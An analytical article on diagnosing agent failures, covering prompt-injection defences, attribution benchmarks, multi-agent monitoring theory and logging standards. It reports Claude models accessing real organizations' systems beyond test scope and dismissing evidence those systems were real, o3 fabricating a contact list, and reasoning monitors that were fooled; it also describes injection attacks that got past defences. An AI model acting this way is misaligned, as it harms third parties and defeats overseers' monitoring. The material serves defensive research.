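
In case I, the second proposal would probably be a payment to 19. The request names 19, so the judge should block the payment to 72. In case U, the second proposal might pay either account, and the judge should allow 72 because the request allows it. AttriGuard can therefore separate the two cases in principle, but only by detecting the injection. A call it allows may be correct, a guess about an unclear request, or the planner's own mistake, which the planner may well repeat on the second try.

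He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo, a simulated environment with email, chat, travel and banking tools. Against four fixed styles of attack, AttriGuard cut the success rate to about 0% on all four models. Without it, the most successful style worked in 33% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also let an attacking program adapt its text to the defence, with up to 200 attempts in each of 61 cases. The program succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with at least 24.6% against the other defences in that test.

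When there was no attack, the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 57.6% to 67.4% on Gemini and fell from 59.8% to 54.4% on Llama. In the timing test, the average time per task rose from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds on Llama, which also processed about twice as much text. A gentler rewrite that only flattened the code-like structures let 12.2% of attacks through in a test on GPT-4.1-mini.

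### When outside text should decide

These results measure protection, but for diagnosis we also need to know how many of the blocked calls came from a planted instruction. That is hard to determine because legitimate data should often change what an agent does. If the company asks the planner to pay the account printed on an emailed invoice, the payment should depend on the email.

He and colleagues exclude the extreme case, in which the user lets outside text fully decide the action that the attacker wants. For example, if the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit, the attacker only has to add an item. The researchers include cases in which outside text decides only part of the task. For instance, a user might ask the agent to write to Alice if a web page is in English and to Bob otherwise. The page's language may determine which of them gets the message,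 but the user's request doesn't allow text on the page to add Carol as a recipient.

In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested whether measures of influence reflect this difference. They began with a score based on *CausalArmor* (2026), a defence that separates the user's request, trusted material such as policies, and untrusted outside text. For their version, they removed each source in turn and measured how much support for the proposed action dropped.

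In 24 constructed cases, the user authorizes an action, and a needed value comes either from the user or from a legitimate tool. For example, the user asks for a transfer to Alice, and the agent gets her account number from the request or from a banking lookup. The action is the same either way, but the score moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases when the value came from the tool, with both scoring models. Real violations, such as a transfer to Mallory instead of Alice, also changed the score, but on average only about half as much. A threshold that never flagged an authorized action caught 25% of the unauthorized ones with one model and 37.5% with the other.

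Ahad and colleagues also gave AttriGuard 240 authorized and 240 unauthorized calls based on the same cases. It blocked 113 of the authorized calls and 87 of the unauthorized ones. A monitor that treated every block as a sign of injection would therefore have been wrong about 113 of the 200 blocked calls. The difference between the two block rates could be due to chance.

The judge blocked 85% of the unauthorized calls it reviewed and 66% of the authorized ones. But 138 unauthorized calls and 70 authorized ones never reached the judge, because the second proposal matched them exactly and they passed automatically. Ahad and colleagues do not establish why the second proposals matched so often.

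AttriGuard still gave useful protection in a live test of 14 tasks. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. A company could reasonably use it to stop payments without treating each block as a diagnosis of the cause.

### Where the number came from, and why the agent chose it

A log of sources wouldn't replace such tests here. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) keeps this kind of log, recording whether each value in a tool call came from the user's request or from a trusted or untrusted tool output. But the supplier lookup returned both 72 and 19, so the source of the number doesn't explain why the planner chose 72.

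*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction. When an agent cancels a flight booking, the decision to cancel may come from a policy, while the booking number comes from the customer's message. The paper's benchmark has 1,396 questions of this kind about recorded runs. The paper's best system found the right source for 64.5% of the test questions, compared with 60.4% for the strongest frontier model it was compared against.

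Every question in the benchmark has exactly one source, but in case U the record may contain nothing that settled the planner's choice of 72 over 19. The 64.5% doesn't measure how often the system would recognize such a case, and a system that must always name a source might well pick the ordinary invoice. Liu and colleagues also trace only the visible history, which doesn't establish what caused the model's decision internally.

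*ARGUS* (2026) checks whether each action that changes something has a complete chain of harmless causes behind it. In the Halden case, the result would depend on what the chain has to justify. If it only has to justify the number, U passes because the supplier lookup is legitimate. If it has to justify the choice between the two accounts, both U and I fail, so the check would detect a problem in each without telling them apart.

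### An unclear request and a planted line together

Suppose the request names no account and the email tells the planner to pay 72. In *ASPI*, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied this combination in 728 scenarios. They removed one necessary detail from each request, so the agent had to ask the user for it, and placed the planted instruction in the answer. Against OpenAI's o3, attacks succeeded 34.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% when the request was complete and the instruction arrived in an ordinary tool output. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2.2% to 35.7%, while for Claude Opus 4.7 it stayed near zero in both settings.

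Most of this increase seems to come from how the instruction reached the agent. When the instruction arrived in an ordinary tool output in both settings, the unclear request raised attack success by only 2 to 5 percentage points on the Gemini models, made almost no difference on GPT-5.4 and lowered attack success on some other models. A log should therefore record who wrote an answer, because text that arrives as the user's reply can contain someone else's words.

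Sehwag and colleagues also found that agents under attack often completed both the user's task and the attacker's. A monitor can then look for an extra action that the user's task doesn't require. This doesn't help in the Halden case, because there is only one payment and the planted line changes only the account.

To see how much the full text can tell us, suppose the planner pays account 72 at these invented rates:

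| | Ordinary email | Email with a planted line |
|---|---|---|
| Request names 19 | 1% | 5% |
| Request names no account | 50% | 95% |

In 100 runs with both defects, the planner pays 72 in 95. Without the planted line, it would still have paid 72 in 50 of the 100, so between 45 and 50 of the 95 failures, about half, would not have happened without the line. With a clear request, the planner would have paid 72 in only 5 runs, so at least 90 of the 95 failures would not have happened without the gap in the request. At least 40 failures therefore needed both defects.

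All 95 failures can have the same request and the same email in the log. A monitor can report with confidence that both defects were present, but the chance that the planted line made a difference in a particular run is close to even. The planner's explanation may not help much. He et al. warn that an agent under an attacker's influence can invent reasons that make the action look justified.

AttriGuard could also miss the injection here. After the rewrite, the email still gives 72 as the account to pay. The planner has a reason to disregard that when the request names account 19, but when the request names no account, the email appears to supply the missing detail. The second proposal may well be 72 again, and the payment would go ahead. An unclear request can thus hide an injection that the same test would catch if the request were clear. The attacks that got past AttriGuard in the adaptive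 test worked in a similar way. They all tried to get the agent to visit a certain website, which could pass for a reasonable way to look up more information.

Labelled datasets of agent runs also face this problem. *AgentDoG* (2026) labels as safe a run in which the agent reads a planted instruction, recognizes it and refuses to follow it. *ATBench* (2026) labels the source of the risk separately from the way the agent failed, and defines the source as the earliest factor that introduces the unsafe condition. In a Halden run with both defects, the request comes first, so this definition would probably select the unclear request even if the failure would not have happened without the email. The definition gives annotators a consistent answer, but a monitor trained on those labels would learn to overlook the planted line.

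The monitor would do better to report both defects and abstain on whether the planted line was necessary. The company needs to fix both defects either way. To find out how much each one contributed, the company would need rates like those in the table, which can only come from runs with a different request or email.

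## Can a monitor identify an error that arises between components?

In the Halden run with a composition error (C), a monitor that checks one component at a time finds nothing wrong. The planner counts accounts from one and the payment component counts them from zero, but both match their own descriptions, because neither description covers how the other component counts.

Composition errors can also come from the order in which components run. Suppose one component deletes a supplier's old bank details and another adds the new ones. Both work, but if the deletion runs first, a payment that falls due in between has no account to go to.

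Components may also rely on each other to check something that neither checks. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, gives the example of a chatbot that passes a contractor's travel request to a booking agent. The chatbot relays the request accurately, but the contractor never mentioned a departure airport or ticket class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually true, and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport.

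Reid and colleagues recommend replacing free text between agents with a form that has fixed fields, so that an empty field stops the booking. This works well for missing values. It wouldn't have helped with Halden, because a field called "account index" would have held a valid 1. The form would have to contain the full account number or specify where the counting starts.

They also recommend checking the final result against the original task. This check would detect the Halden error but would not distinguish it from an error caused by a planted instruction.

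### When each monitor has part of the record

Bollig credits the theory of diagnosis with several monitors to a 2000 paper by Debouk, Lafortune and Teneketzis. Each monitor receives its own part of the record. A system is *codiagnosable* if, whenever a fault occurs, at least one monitor can be certain of it within a bounded delay. Write P_j for the projection that keeps only what monitor j receives. The earlier condition D, for a run s that ends in a fault and a continuation t, then becomes

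$$(\exists j)\,(\forall \omega \in L)\;\big[\,P_j(\omega) = P_j(st) \Rightarrow \omega \text{ contains the fault}\,\big]$$

The choice of j comes after the choice of run, so different monitors may catch different runs.

The payment agent can fail this condition even if both components keep good logs. Suppose some Halden invoices go to 19 and others to 72, and that each component comes in two versions, one that counts from one and one that counts from zero. One monitor reads the planner's log and another reads the payment component's log. Neither knows which version is on the other side. When the planner sends "1", there are four possible runs:

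| Planner counts from | Payment component counts from | Planner's log | Payment component's log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | one | chose 19, sent "1" | received "1", paid 19 | correct |
| zero | zero | chose 72, sent "1" | received "1", paid 72 | correct |
| one | zero | chose 19, sent "1" | received "1", paid 72 | wrong account |
| zero | one | chose 72, sent "1" | received "1", paid 19 | wrong account |

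Each entry in the planner's log appears in one correct run and one wrong run, as does each entry in the payment component's log. A monitor that reads only one log therefore can't determine whether a run is correct, whatever method it uses, but anyone with both logs always can. If the four runs are equally likely, a monitor with one log will be right no more than half the time on average.

Combining the monitors' verdicts doesn't help here, because both monitors would have to return "inconclusive" in all four runs. To tell the runs apart, the monitors have to share the values in their logs.

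A written convention can replace some of that sharing. If the planner is certain to count from one, the second and fourth runs are impossible. A payment to 72 after the payment component receives "1" then proves the mismatch, and that component's monitor can diagnose it alone. But if someone later installs a planner that counts from zero, the same monitor will report a fault in a correct payment.

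The paired-copy test extends to codiagnosability. It uses one copy of the model that may contain the fault, plus a fault-free copy for each monitor. Each fault-free copy has to match only what its monitor receives. For a model with 20 states, the test involves at most 800 combinations with one monitor and 16,000 with two. With ten, it could involve up to about 410 trillion, so the test is practical only for a few monitors at a time. *Decentralized Failure Diagnosis of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* extends codiagnosability to models with probabilities, where a single central monitor is the case with one projection.

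### Confirming a fault and confirming its absence

Being able to confirm faults is equivalent to being able to clear healthy runs only when there is a single monitor. Bollig shows that with several monitors, a system can have either property without the other.

In one of Bollig's examples, an error produces a signal one step later that reaches either monitor 1 or monitor 2, but not both. The monitor that receives the signal can confirm the error. Before any error occurs, neither monitor can rule one out, because the other might already have received the signal.

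The reverse happens in another example, where at the first step either an error occurs or one of the two monitors receives a signal that all is well. In a healthy run, the monitor that receives the signal can rule out an error at once. After an error, both monitors' records are blank, so neither monitor can tell whether an error occurred or the other monitor received the signal.

If we remove the fourth run from the table, the payment agent behaves like the second example. A 72 in the planner's log or a 19 in the payment log then proves that the run was correct, and every correct run has one of these. A single monitor still can't confirm the mismatch in the third run.

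In this case, however, collecting the verdicts is enough. At least one monitor clears every healthy run, so a run that none of them clears must be faulty. Likewise, if some monitor always confirms a fault within five steps and none has confirmed one, then no fault had occurred as of five steps ago. The monitors have to share their logs only when they can guarantee neither a clearance for every healthy run nor a confirmation of every fault, as with all four runs.

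### Blaming the agent for a lost message

Even with a complete log, a method can miss an error between components because its list of possible causes doesn't include that kind of error. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) measures how much this matters in a simulated payment business. In each episode, an agent handles one order and must work out whether the customer's payment went through. It relies on four systems, including a payment processor and a bank feed. Messages telling these systems about events may arrive late, twice, out of order or not at all. If a message about a successful payment is lost, an agent may reasonably close the case, leaving the customer charged but without the goods.

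Because the agents are fixed procedures rather than language models, Sharma can restore one message and rerun the episode knowing that nothing else has changed. To test methods for finding the cause, Sharma took episodes that an agent handled correctly and added faults until the agent lost money. The 545 test episodes were of four types: one fault caused the loss, two faults caused it together, either of two faults was enough, or the agent itself was to blame. Each episode also contained harmless faults. In an earlier version without them, a rule that blamed the earliest faulty message was right every time, because there was nothing else to blame.

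The table shows how often each method found the planted cause.

| Method | One fault (169) | Two faults needed (126) | Either fault enough (70) | Agent at fault (180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the earliest late or missing message | 7% | 13% | 53% | 0% |
| Change the agent's steps one at a time | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Repair messages one at a time | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Find the smallest set of messages whose repair removes the loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

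The second row contains zeros because the method can only select one of the agent's steps as the cause, never a message. Sharma says no experiment is needed to show this, but the experiment did measure the financial effect. The method attributed $114,383.40 of losses from faulty messages to the agent's decisions, and making the repairs it recommended recovered none of the money. In one episode, it recommended shipping the order immediately. That would have worked, but the agent had no evidence at the time that the customer had paid.

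A lost message is a simpler fault than two components counting differently, because the connection itself failed. But a monitor that can only attribute a failure to an agent or a step has no correct verdict for either fault, so the Halden handoff needed its own entry in the list of components.

### When either of two faults is enough

Philosophers call an outcome *overdetermined* when it has two causes, either of which would have been enough. In Sharma's overdetermined episodes, repairing one message doesn't prevent the loss, because the other still causes it. A method that repairs one message at a time therefore gives both messages a score of zero, the same score it gives a harmless fault.

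This is easy to confuse with a case where two faults do harm only in combination. In one of Sharma's episodes, a lost message and a reordered one together cost $28, and repairing either would have prevented the whole loss. The second column below shows the example changed so that either fault alone is enough to cause the loss.

| | Both faults needed | Either fault enough |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by repairing the first | $28 | $0 |
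| Saved by repairing the second | $28 | $0 |
| Saved by repairing both | $28 | $28 |
| Shapley value of each fault | $14 | $14 |

The Shapley value is a standard way to divide a total among contributors by averaging what each adds over every order in which they could join. It gives $14 to each fault in both columns, even though repairing either fault is enough in the first column and the second requires repairing both. For someone deciding what to fix, the smallest sufficient set of repairs is more useful. In Reiter's terms, this set is a hitting set for the combinations of faults that could cause the loss. Finding it took 2.3 reruns per episode, compared with 280.1 for the Shapley values.

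Overdetermination may be uncommon. When Sharma let the simulator generate faults at its usual rates, each repair made alone scored zero in 5.6% of the episodes with losses from messages. In 27.8%, the savings from individual repairs didn't add up to the total. These rates describe the simulator, and nobody knows how often real agents have redundant faults.

Some definitions of the task assume that there is always one main error. *DCFA* (2026), a method for finding errors in multi-agent systems, defines the decisive error as the step whose correction reduces the failure most, even when several errors contribute. If either of two errors is enough to cause the failure, correcting only one step doesn't reduce it, so the definition can't distinguish those errors from harmless steps. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead asks for a set of plausible steps, each with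 a reason. This is better, but the answer "step 3 and step 8" could mean that both steps need repair or that experts disagree about which one does, so a monitor should report these cases differently.

### Harm without a decisive step

Reid and colleagues list three reasons why nobody may be able to say which agent caused a failure. The record may be incomplete, or the decisive step may be hard to find even in a complete record. There may also be no decisive step, because the harm came from many reasonable actions interacting. They call this last case *diffuse causation*, and say that the failure can then be attributed only to the participating agents together.

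Their most detailed example of agents going wrong together began with an identifiable fabrication by one agent, so it isn't a pure case of an error arising between components. In a public experiment called AI Village, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days. Each step after the fabrication made some sense given the information the agents had.

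For a purer case, suppose 25 purchasing agents share a monthly budget of £10,000, and each may spend up to £500. Each spends £450, which is within its limit, but the total is £11,250. Cancelling one or two purchases wouldn't have kept the total within budget, but cancelling any three would have. There are 2,300 possible sets of three, so naming one of them as the cause would be arbitrary.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) avoids this choice with a measure of responsibility based on how many actions would have to change together to prevent the outcome. Each of two redundant commands gets one half, and each of the 25 agents in the budget example would get one third. These numbers are degrees of responsibility rather than shares, so they don't have to add up to one. The paper also distinguishes causing the harm from breaking a rule. All 25 agents contributed to the overspending, but none broke a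 rule.

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose a number for harm that comes from a combination of agents. Let v(S) be the reduction in the probability of harm if the agents in S do nothing, and let A be the set of all agents. The *synergy residual* is

$$\rho = \frac{v(A) - \sum_{a \in A} v(\{a\})}{v(A)}$$

In the budget example, removing any one agent does not prevent the overspending but removing all of them does, so ρ is 1. Sardianos and colleagues call a high value "a positive finding" because it shows that the combination of agents produced the harm.

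But the residual misses the Halden error. Removing either the planner or the payment component would have prevented the payment, so each gets a value of 1, and ρ is (1 − 2)/1, or −1. This would suggest that individual agents were decisive, when the fault was in how they were joined. The formula measures the effect of removing agents, but testing for a mismatch of conventions requires changing one agent to count the way the other does.

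### Is "the interaction" a diagnosis?

There is a good argument for letting a monitor attribute a failure to an interaction. The interaction is sometimes the true cause, and a monitor that must name one agent will be wrong in all such cases. In tests based on records of real robot accidents, Du and Chen found that language models acting as judges always named a culprit, even when no one was at fault, while their own system correctly named no one in those cases.

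The argument against accepting "the interaction" as a diagnosis is that it fits almost any failure of a system with several parts. Like "the model is faulty", it can be true but unhelpful. A monitor could also give this answer whenever it failed to find a decisive step, in which case it would in effect be abstaining.

I think a monitor has identified an error between components only if its diagnosis specifies a change to the connection that would have prevented the failure. "The planner counts from one and the payment component counts from zero" and "nothing compares the total with the budget" both specify such a change, but "the agents miscoordinated" does not.

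A diagnosis can meet this standard without identifying which component was wrong. In the Halden case, either component could change its convention, and without a specification of the correct convention, no record will show which component should change. The monitor has still isolated the kind of fault and located it at the handoff.

Missing checks are harder to diagnose in this way. Du and Chen can treat a failure to act as a cause, such as a supervisor never ordering a robot to stop, but only if someone recorded beforehand that the supervisor had to give that order. When two components each rely on the other to check a value, there may be no record that either one had to check it.

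### Several causes in one real case

In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and two earlier posts describe several causes.

The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. Neither knew the connection was open, although either could have found out by checking. The prompts also didn't state which systems were in scope, and in one case the fictional company had the same name as a real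 one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the tests relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

The first of these causes resembles the Halden mismatch. A prompt that rules out internet access is normal in a sealed test, and an open connection is normal in a test that allows access, so someone has to compare the two to see the contradiction.

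The models' own behaviour also contributed. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September, it had concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic now says its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they relied only on what Claude said it believed.

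The transcripts alone contained a lot of evidence that something was wrong. Anthropic showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the tool outputs from its incident one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in about 1% of its actions. A monitor could have used the same outputs, but Anthropic found that its new monitors for reading a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the incident because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated.

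Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. In July it also thought that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. If both views are right, the incidents resemble Sharma's episodes in which two faults cause harm only when they occur together, and fixing either fault would have been enough.

Neither one is a complete diagnosis, though. In reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder of the scope made the model stop immediately 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The effect of the missing instruction therefore depended on how strongly the model tended to continue what it was doing. Anthropic searched its training data and earlier models for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

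Using the same categories as for the payment agent, the missing scope was an underspecified request, the misunderstanding about the connection was a composition error, and the models' disregard for the evidence was a separate component fault. Each needs a different repair. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state the scope in every prompt and to verify before each test that the environment is sealed. It is also changing how it trains its models, because sealing the environment would not correct their reasoning.

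## Which log fields make the causes distinguishable?

The Halden examples suggest that a monitor needs the full request, the email with its sender, the planner's choice and both sides of the handoff. But those runs have only four steps, and we already knew the causes when we picked the fields. Two benchmarks remove fields from longer logs and measure how well language models can still find where a failure began. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated their runs with a program, so they knew where each fault entered. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected failures of working agents and labelled them by hand.

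### A wrong reference that takes effect later

In each of Zhu and Pu's runs, a chain of components has to update one record (a ticket, a document or an order) and then check the result. The components pass along a reference, a short name that a later component looks up in a registry. The registry has valid entries for both the correct record and an alternative one.

To plant a fault, the program makes one component select the reference to the wrong record. The fault isn't visible at first, because the reference is valid and no component has used it yet. Some steps later, another component looks up the reference and gets the wrong record. The update succeeds on that record, and a final check finds the mismatch. The Halden composition error likewise does no damage until the payment component looks up "account 1".

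The faulty runs form 108 matched pairs. The two runs in a pair share the same task, sequence of components, wrong update and final error, but the wrong reference enters at a different component in each. Zhu and Pu added 96 healthy runs, for a total of 312. Each of nine components introduces the fault in 24 runs, so a monitor that always picked the same component would be right for one in nine faulty runs.

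They sorted the log fields into seven groups. The last column gives a rough equivalent in the payment agent.

| Group | Contents | In the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | which component acted, and in what kind of step | "planner", "payment component" |
| Decision | the selected reference and the kind of binding | the planner's "account 1" |
| Provenance | the registry and retrieved documents | the supplier's account list, the email |
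| Relations | which step depends on which | the handoff from planner to payment |
| State | tool inputs and results, memory operations | the payment call and its result |
| Verification | expected and actual target | 19 expected, 72 paid |
| Final status | step status and error text | "ok" |

The "provenance" group contains material that a value could have come from. This differs from the earlier definition of provenance, in which a provenance link records the value's actual source.

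Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol read the logs. For each run, they had to decide whether a fault had occurred, which of two types it was, and which component and step had introduced it.

### Detecting the failure without finding its origin

With full logs, every model detected the faults with an F1 score of at least 99.3%. (F1 combines the share of faults a monitor finds with the share of its reports that are correct.) Finding the step where a fault originated was harder. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 identified that step correctly in 97.2% of faulty runs, GPT-5.5 in 90.3%, DeepSeek in 84.7% and Qwen in 33.8%.

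Zhu and Pu then repeated the test with three reduced versions of the log. One kept only metadata, such as step types, statuses, tool names and arguments. The other two kept only fields that map onto OpenTelemetry and OpenInference, two standards for recording what software does. With all three, detection F1 stayed at 99.5% or higher, but no model found the origin step in more than 0.5% of faulty runs. About 98% of the models' answers named the visible symptom, the wrong update, so they weren't guessing at random.

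The high detection scores depend on the final check, which fails in every faulty run. The payment agent has no such check, so its metadata wouldn't reveal the failure. A high F1 is also easy to reach here, because 216 of the 312 runs are faulty and a monitor that reported a fault in every run would score 81.8%.

### Removing one group of fields at a time

For the next test, Zhu and Pu hid one group at a time in 216 of the runs, 144 of them faulty. The table shows how often each model found the origin step.

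| Model | All fields | Without decision | Without provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.1% | 0% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.3% | 0% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88.9% | 0% | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 40.3% | 0% | 20.9% |

When a smaller log held only the decision, provenance and verification groups, the models found the origin of the failure in 5.6% to 61.8% of cases. Adding the identity group raised this to between 86.1% and 100%. With only state, verification and final status, every model scored 0%, because those fields describe what happened after the wrong choice.

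More fields did not always improve accuracy. Hiding tool inputs and results left four of the five models at least as accurate as before. Every model then scored at least 81.2%, which is at least double Qwen's earlier accuracy. Removing a field can help a real monitor, although it could not help the best possible one. Zhu and Pu suggest that details from later steps draw models towards those steps.

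Zhu and Pu conclude that reliable attribution needs explicit links between decisions and their sources, but their results support this only indirectly. The links between steps are in the relations group, and without that group the models still scored between 56.2% and 100%. Hiding provenance removed the registry and the documents themselves. Zhu and Pu leave a test of explicit links to future work.

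### Why the zero is partly built in

The two runs in each pair differ only in their decision content. When Zhu and Pu hide that content, the two records are identical in all 108 pairs, which they confirmed by comparing the complete text given to the model. Any answer a monitor gives for that shared record is correct for at most one of the two runs, so no monitor can be expected to find the origin in more than half of these runs.

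This limit comes from the benchmark's design. If the wrong choice had also left a trace in another group of fields, such as a memory entry, hiding the decision content might have done much less harm. So the experiment doesn't prove that every agent's log needs decision content.

The design limits the score to 50%, so it doesn't fully explain the zero. The models scored zero because 98.1% of their answers named the step that looked up the reference, which is never the origin, when they could have abstained. The scores with metadata and the two standards are near zero for the same reason, since those versions of the log also leave out the selected reference.

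Without the provenance and identity fields, the two records in a pair still differ, because the decision content remains. The losses from removing these fields therefore show how much these five models relied on them, and a better monitor might lose less. Without the registry, for instance, a monitor has to find another way to work out which reference is wrong.

### Abstaining when two origins fit

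Zhu and Pu also tested whether the models abstain when they should. They gave the models records that fitted two origins exactly and told them to answer "insufficient evidence" if the log did not support a single origin. Some of these ambiguous records contained very few fields, while others contained as many as possible without revealing the origin.

On the sparse records, no model gave an unsupported answer. On the rich ones, DeepSeek and Qwen named an origin every time. The table shows these results and the effect of a stricter instruction to rule out the alternative origins before answering. An abstention counts as needless if it was on a rich record that identified the origin.

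| Model | Unsupported answers, basic instruction | Unsupported answers, strict instruction | Needless abstentions, basic | Needless abstentions, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Some of the models seem to respond to the amount of evidence rather than to whether it separates the candidate causes. Adding fields to a log without checking which causes they separate may therefore make the monitor more confident without making it more accurate.

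The stricter instruction clearly helped Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, extra needless abstentions offset most of the gain. The share of all records it handled correctly, either by naming the right origin or by abstaining when it should, rose only from 74.7% to 75.7%. For DeepSeek and Qwen, that share fell by about 12 points because the instruction made them worse at naming the origin when the evidence was sufficient.

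### A second kind of fault

All the faults so far involve a wrong reference. A smaller test covers a different fault, in which one component accepts evidence that has not been reconciled with the rest. Any of five components can make this mistake in each of five cases, which gives 25 faulty runs. GPT-5.6 Sol found the origin in 23 of them with the full log and in none without the decision content, although it still correctly classified 96.7% of runs as faulty or healthy. Removing the decision content again leaves groups of five identical records, so the best possible accuracy at finding the origin is 20%.

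Zhu and Pu also repeated the main tests on 216 runs that they had set aside before testing any model. Accuracy with the full log changed by at most 4.9 points. The same program generated the new runs, though, so they show only that the result doesn't depend on particular tasks. In all the runs, original and new, the log includes the expected target, the fault is a single discrete choice and a final check always catches it, but few working agents have logs like that.

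### What OpenTelemetry and OpenInference can record

Zhu and Pu made the two standards-based versions by conservative projection, keeping only the fields in their log that had a direct, generic equivalent in each standard. The standards allow much more than these fields. Both projections kept the same fields, so the two near-zero results are really one result.

OpenTelemetry's basic unit is the span, a record of one operation such as a call to a model or a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* ranks the fields for AI systems by how strongly it recommends them:

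- **Required:** the type of operation and the provider of the model.
- **Recommended:** the tool's name and the number of tokens, among others.
- **Opt-in:** the instructions, the messages to and from the model, the tool arguments, the tool results and the retrieved documents.

The logging software should leave out the opt-in content by default because it is often large and may be sensitive. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes the same default, in which the log holds only metadata such as model names, token counts and durations. For the payment agent, this log would be little more than the four-line log with timings, and it wouldn't include the account number from the payment call.

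With the opt-in fields on, the log can include the request, the email's text and the payment call's arguments. Each message also has a role, such as "user" or "tool", so a monitor can distinguish the company's request from text that a tool returned. But the role doesn't identify who wrote the email, and it can be misleading when planted text arrives as part of the user's reply, as in the attacks Sehwag and colleagues studied.

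Some evidence can be missing even then. For retrieved documents, the conventions specify at least an identifier and a relevance score, but not the text. If someone deletes the email after the payment, its identifier won't show whether it contained a planted line. Logging software may also shorten long messages, which could remove that line.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for an agent's name, identifier and version, which can help identify composition errors. An engineer who knows that version 2 of the planner counts accounts from zero can use the version number to find a mismatch with another component, even if neither component reports it. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the available fields, but none links a decision to the text that led to it.

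OpenInference has similar fields. According to documentation on Mintlify, they hold the prompt, the response, the retrieved documents and the tool arguments. Arize, an observability company that develops OpenInference, also lists "DECISION" as a span type. That label could help a monitor find the relevant step, but it doesn't show what the decision was based on. Arize expects the two standards to converge.

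These details may change. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that the AI conventions now have their own repository. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, reported that the conventions were still in development in August 2026, with no official release. In November, OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) described tests in which AI agents write the code that adds the conventions to new frameworks.

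OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems store sensitive content separately and put only a reference to it in the span. A company can then restrict who reads its customers' emails without losing the evidence. A monitor needs access to both the stored content and the log to tell an unclear request from a planted instruction.

### Removing inputs from the logs of real failures

TraceElephant, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, contains 220 failures from 380 runs of three systems. Captain-Agent assembles a new team of agents for each task, Magentic-One has an orchestrator that directs a fixed team, and SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software. A small program between each system and its language model recorded every request and response, so the log contains what each component read as well as what it wrote. The metadata includes the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and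 the system's code.

Three annotators named the responsible component and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch a mistake and didn't, they blamed that component. Their agreement before discussion, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. They settled uncertain cases together, but the figure for steps suggests that some failures have no obvious single origin.

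The table shows the results for GPT-4o, an older model, when it could browse the log freely and had the correct answer to the task.

| Log | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues describe the difference between the last row and the first as an improvement of up to 76% in finding the step, a gain of 13 percentage points. Removing both kinds of information causes a smaller loss than the two separate losses added together, probably because the two kinds overlap. For example, the task appears in the metadata and usually also in the inputs.

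Chen and colleagues also examined the 184 failures in Who&When, an earlier benchmark whose logs contain only the agents' outputs. They judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them, or about 39 failures. In one case, they reran the original system to restore the missing inputs, which made the cause much clearer. The 21% reflects their judgment of what developers can work out and does not prove that two causes leave identical records. The share of failures that are impossible to attribute from these logs could be lower, if a better reader could resolve some of them, or higher, because 21% is a minimum.

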